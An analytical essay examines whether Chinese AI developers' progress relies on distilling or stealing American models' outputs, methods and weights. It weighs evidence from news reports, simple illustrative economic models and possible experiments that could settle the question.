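The earlier model of stolen methods suggests that copying can be the core of a company's strategy even if it costs little. In that model, a successful theft doubles what each unit of research achieves, and the leader's protection, d, is 30. For distillation, d should be much lower because American developers sell access to their AI models.

With d = 0.1 and a budget of 40, a developer does best to spend about 3% of its budget on copying. This raises its average capability from 40 to about 75. (The doubling is an invented number, and nobody has measured the real effect.)

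A trailing company may depend heavily on copying without spending much on it, so low spending doesn't refute the agencies' claim that copying is the core of the companies' strategy. But even if that claim is true, it wouldn't confirm Hirshleifer's prediction, which is about the share of resources devoted to taking and not about how much the taking achieves.

The amount of copied data is an equally poor measure of its importance. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion copied tokens would be around 0.1% of the total. But developers can use a small amount of carefully chosen data to teach a particular skill, as the Shanghai researchers tried to do with 10,750 examples. The agencies inferred that distillation is the core partly from the scale of the campaigns, but scale alone can't establish that.

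### Methods, code and weights

Distillation is the best-documented form of copying, but it may not be the most damaging. On the day of the agencies' advisory, Google's Threat Intelligence Group warned that hackers increasingly target AI companies' models and source code, CNN reported. The warning doesn't show that any state has obtained a leading model's weights, but a state that had done so would try to keep it secret.

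Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain why a state might prefer to steal algorithmic insights rather than weights. Stolen weights give a thief only one model, whereas an insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more useful. Someone who had stolen this method before it was published could have used it to improve each model they trained later.

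The gain also grows with the thief's computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms multiply that growth by roughly three, so effective computing power has grown about 15-fold a year. A state with limited chips can't match the fivefold growth, so the threefold gain from algorithms matters more to it.

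Some insights stay valuable for years and others only for weeks, until a rival finds the same thing independently. Some of the most valuable are small enough to pass on in a casual conversation, such as the idea behind the transformer, the design that modern language models are based on.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who lacks the means to use an insight could sell it to someone better equipped. So, contrary to the earlier conclusion, a state with little research of its own may have good reason to steal methods if it can sell them or trade them for access to an ally's AI.

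Distillation can also reveal some methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders easily noticed the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Copiers particularly want the text of those steps because it shows how a model solves a problem, not only what it concludes, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* (French for "Anthropic thinks it has found how to protect Claude from its copiers").

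### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese AI has gone from up to five years behind American AI to a few months behind, according to DW. In mid-2026, Z.AI's GLM 5.2 came within one percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a test of how well models carry out tasks independently, at about a fifth of the cost, the Miami Herald reported.

The gap is probably larger than this result suggests, though it may still be a matter of months. One test is a narrow basis for judging it, and Anthropic had by then developed Mythos and Fable 5, which were more capable than Opus 4.8. A model that has learned from another model's answers may also do well on the kinds of task those answers cover and worse on unfamiliar ones.

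In the growth illustration, where the leader improves by 50% a year, a developer six months behind has about 82% of the leader's capability. In the earlier model, such a near rival should do its own research but may still want the leader's methods. The six companies seem to behave roughly this way. They buy or extract answers cheaply while still developing and training their own models.

All six accused companies have substantial research programmes, which also fits this version of the model better than the simplest one, in which those furthest behind gain most from copying. OpenAI told the House of Representatives in February that most attempts at distillation came from China and only a few from Russia, according to Caixin. But American investigators may look hardest at China and may not bother to name a small company that distils a little.

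The record provides less evidence about states, because a company may distil simply to save money, whatever its government wants. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but don't instruct companies to distil American models. Some developers have also asked the industry regulator which uses of foreign models it considers acceptable. They presumably wouldn't need to ask if the government were directing the copying.

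### Does copying keep China close?

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The timing fits this explanation, as do the skills the companies allegedly sought, such as reasoning and programming, which are among the hardest to develop. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers had noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024, before the current dispute.

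One would also expect a company that copies to lag by a few months, because it can't distil a model until that model is available and then needs time to collect answers and train on them. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

China could get ahead even if copying is essential to its progress. Bessent's stronger conclusion in September, that China "can never get ahead" because it distils American models, therefore doesn't follow. The agencies say that the companies try to take the best abilities of each American model. Suppose one American model scores 90 in programming and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 60 and 90, so that each averages 75. A Chinese model that reached 90% of the better score in each subject would average 81, which is higher than either.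 Its developer could also improve it with its own research.

### Or does domestic skill do most of the work?

Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also give algorithmic innovation part of the credit for DeepSeek's models, which competed with leading American ones after training with about a tenth of the computing power. (They count distillation among those innovations.)

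Anthropic's figures offer some support for this view. DeepSeek, whose R1 model made it famous, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, and MiniMax for nearly 80%. If the number of exchanges mattered most, MiniMax should have been far ahead of DeepSeek. But DeepSeek may have asked better questions or relied more on other American models.

If American models' answers were enough on their own, any developer with the money to buy them could build a model only months behind the leader. Access is easier to buy in Europe or India than in China. European and Indian developers may have held back from copying because the terms of use forbid it, but they would also have needed the engineers and chips to turn the answers into a competitive model.

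The two explanations compete less directly than the public argument suggests. If copying doubles what research achieves, a company whose research alone would give it 40 units of capability reaches 80 by copying. One can then truthfully say both that copying accounts for half of its capability and that research accounts for all of it, since without research the company would have nothing to double. The useful question for policy is how much capability a company would lose if it could no longer copy.

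### Data that would settle it

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that its new defences had cut the amount of data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. According to Clubic, the company measured this itself and doesn't know how long the defences will last. It also gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic, which would be worth tens of millions of dollars at an assumed $10 per million tokens. Protecting their models may therefore cost American companies about as much as copying them costs Chinese companies.

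Suppose that all American developers blocked distillation equally well, and that a Chinese company starts with 80% of the leader's capability while the leader improves by 50% a year. If the company depends mainly on copying and can improve by only 10% a year without it, it will have 59% of the leader's capability after a year. If domestic skill does most of the work and it can still improve by 45% a year, it will have 77%. (These growth rates are invented, but a difference of that size should be visible on good tests.)

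In practice the comparison will be harder to interpret. Companies that lose access to Claude's answers can turn to other American models or keep using data they have already collected. The United States also tightened its chip restrictions about a month after Anthropic's announcement, so if Chinese models fall behind in 2027, either measure could be the cause.

Comparing companies and skills would help to separate the effects of a chip shortage from those of losing access to Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, MiniMax mainly sought Claude's ability to carry out programming tasks independently, and had almost 90 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did. A chip shortage should slow progress in every skill, while losing Claude's answers should slow MiniMax more than DeepSeek and affect programming most.

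A direct experiment would be better still. Anthropic presumably has records of many of the 16 million exchanges. It could train one version of a freely available Chinese model from before the alleged copying on those exchanges, and another version on the same amount of ordinary data. The difference in performance between the two would show roughly how much training on the exchanges helped. Chinese developers could run the same comparison on their own models, and some probably have.

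Knowing when each skill first appeared would also help. If a Chinese model gains a skill before any American model has it, it didn't learn that skill from an American model's answers. If Chinese models always gain new abilities a few months after American ones, the evidence of copying is stronger, though a skilled laboratory that only followed the leader's published ideas would produce the same pattern.
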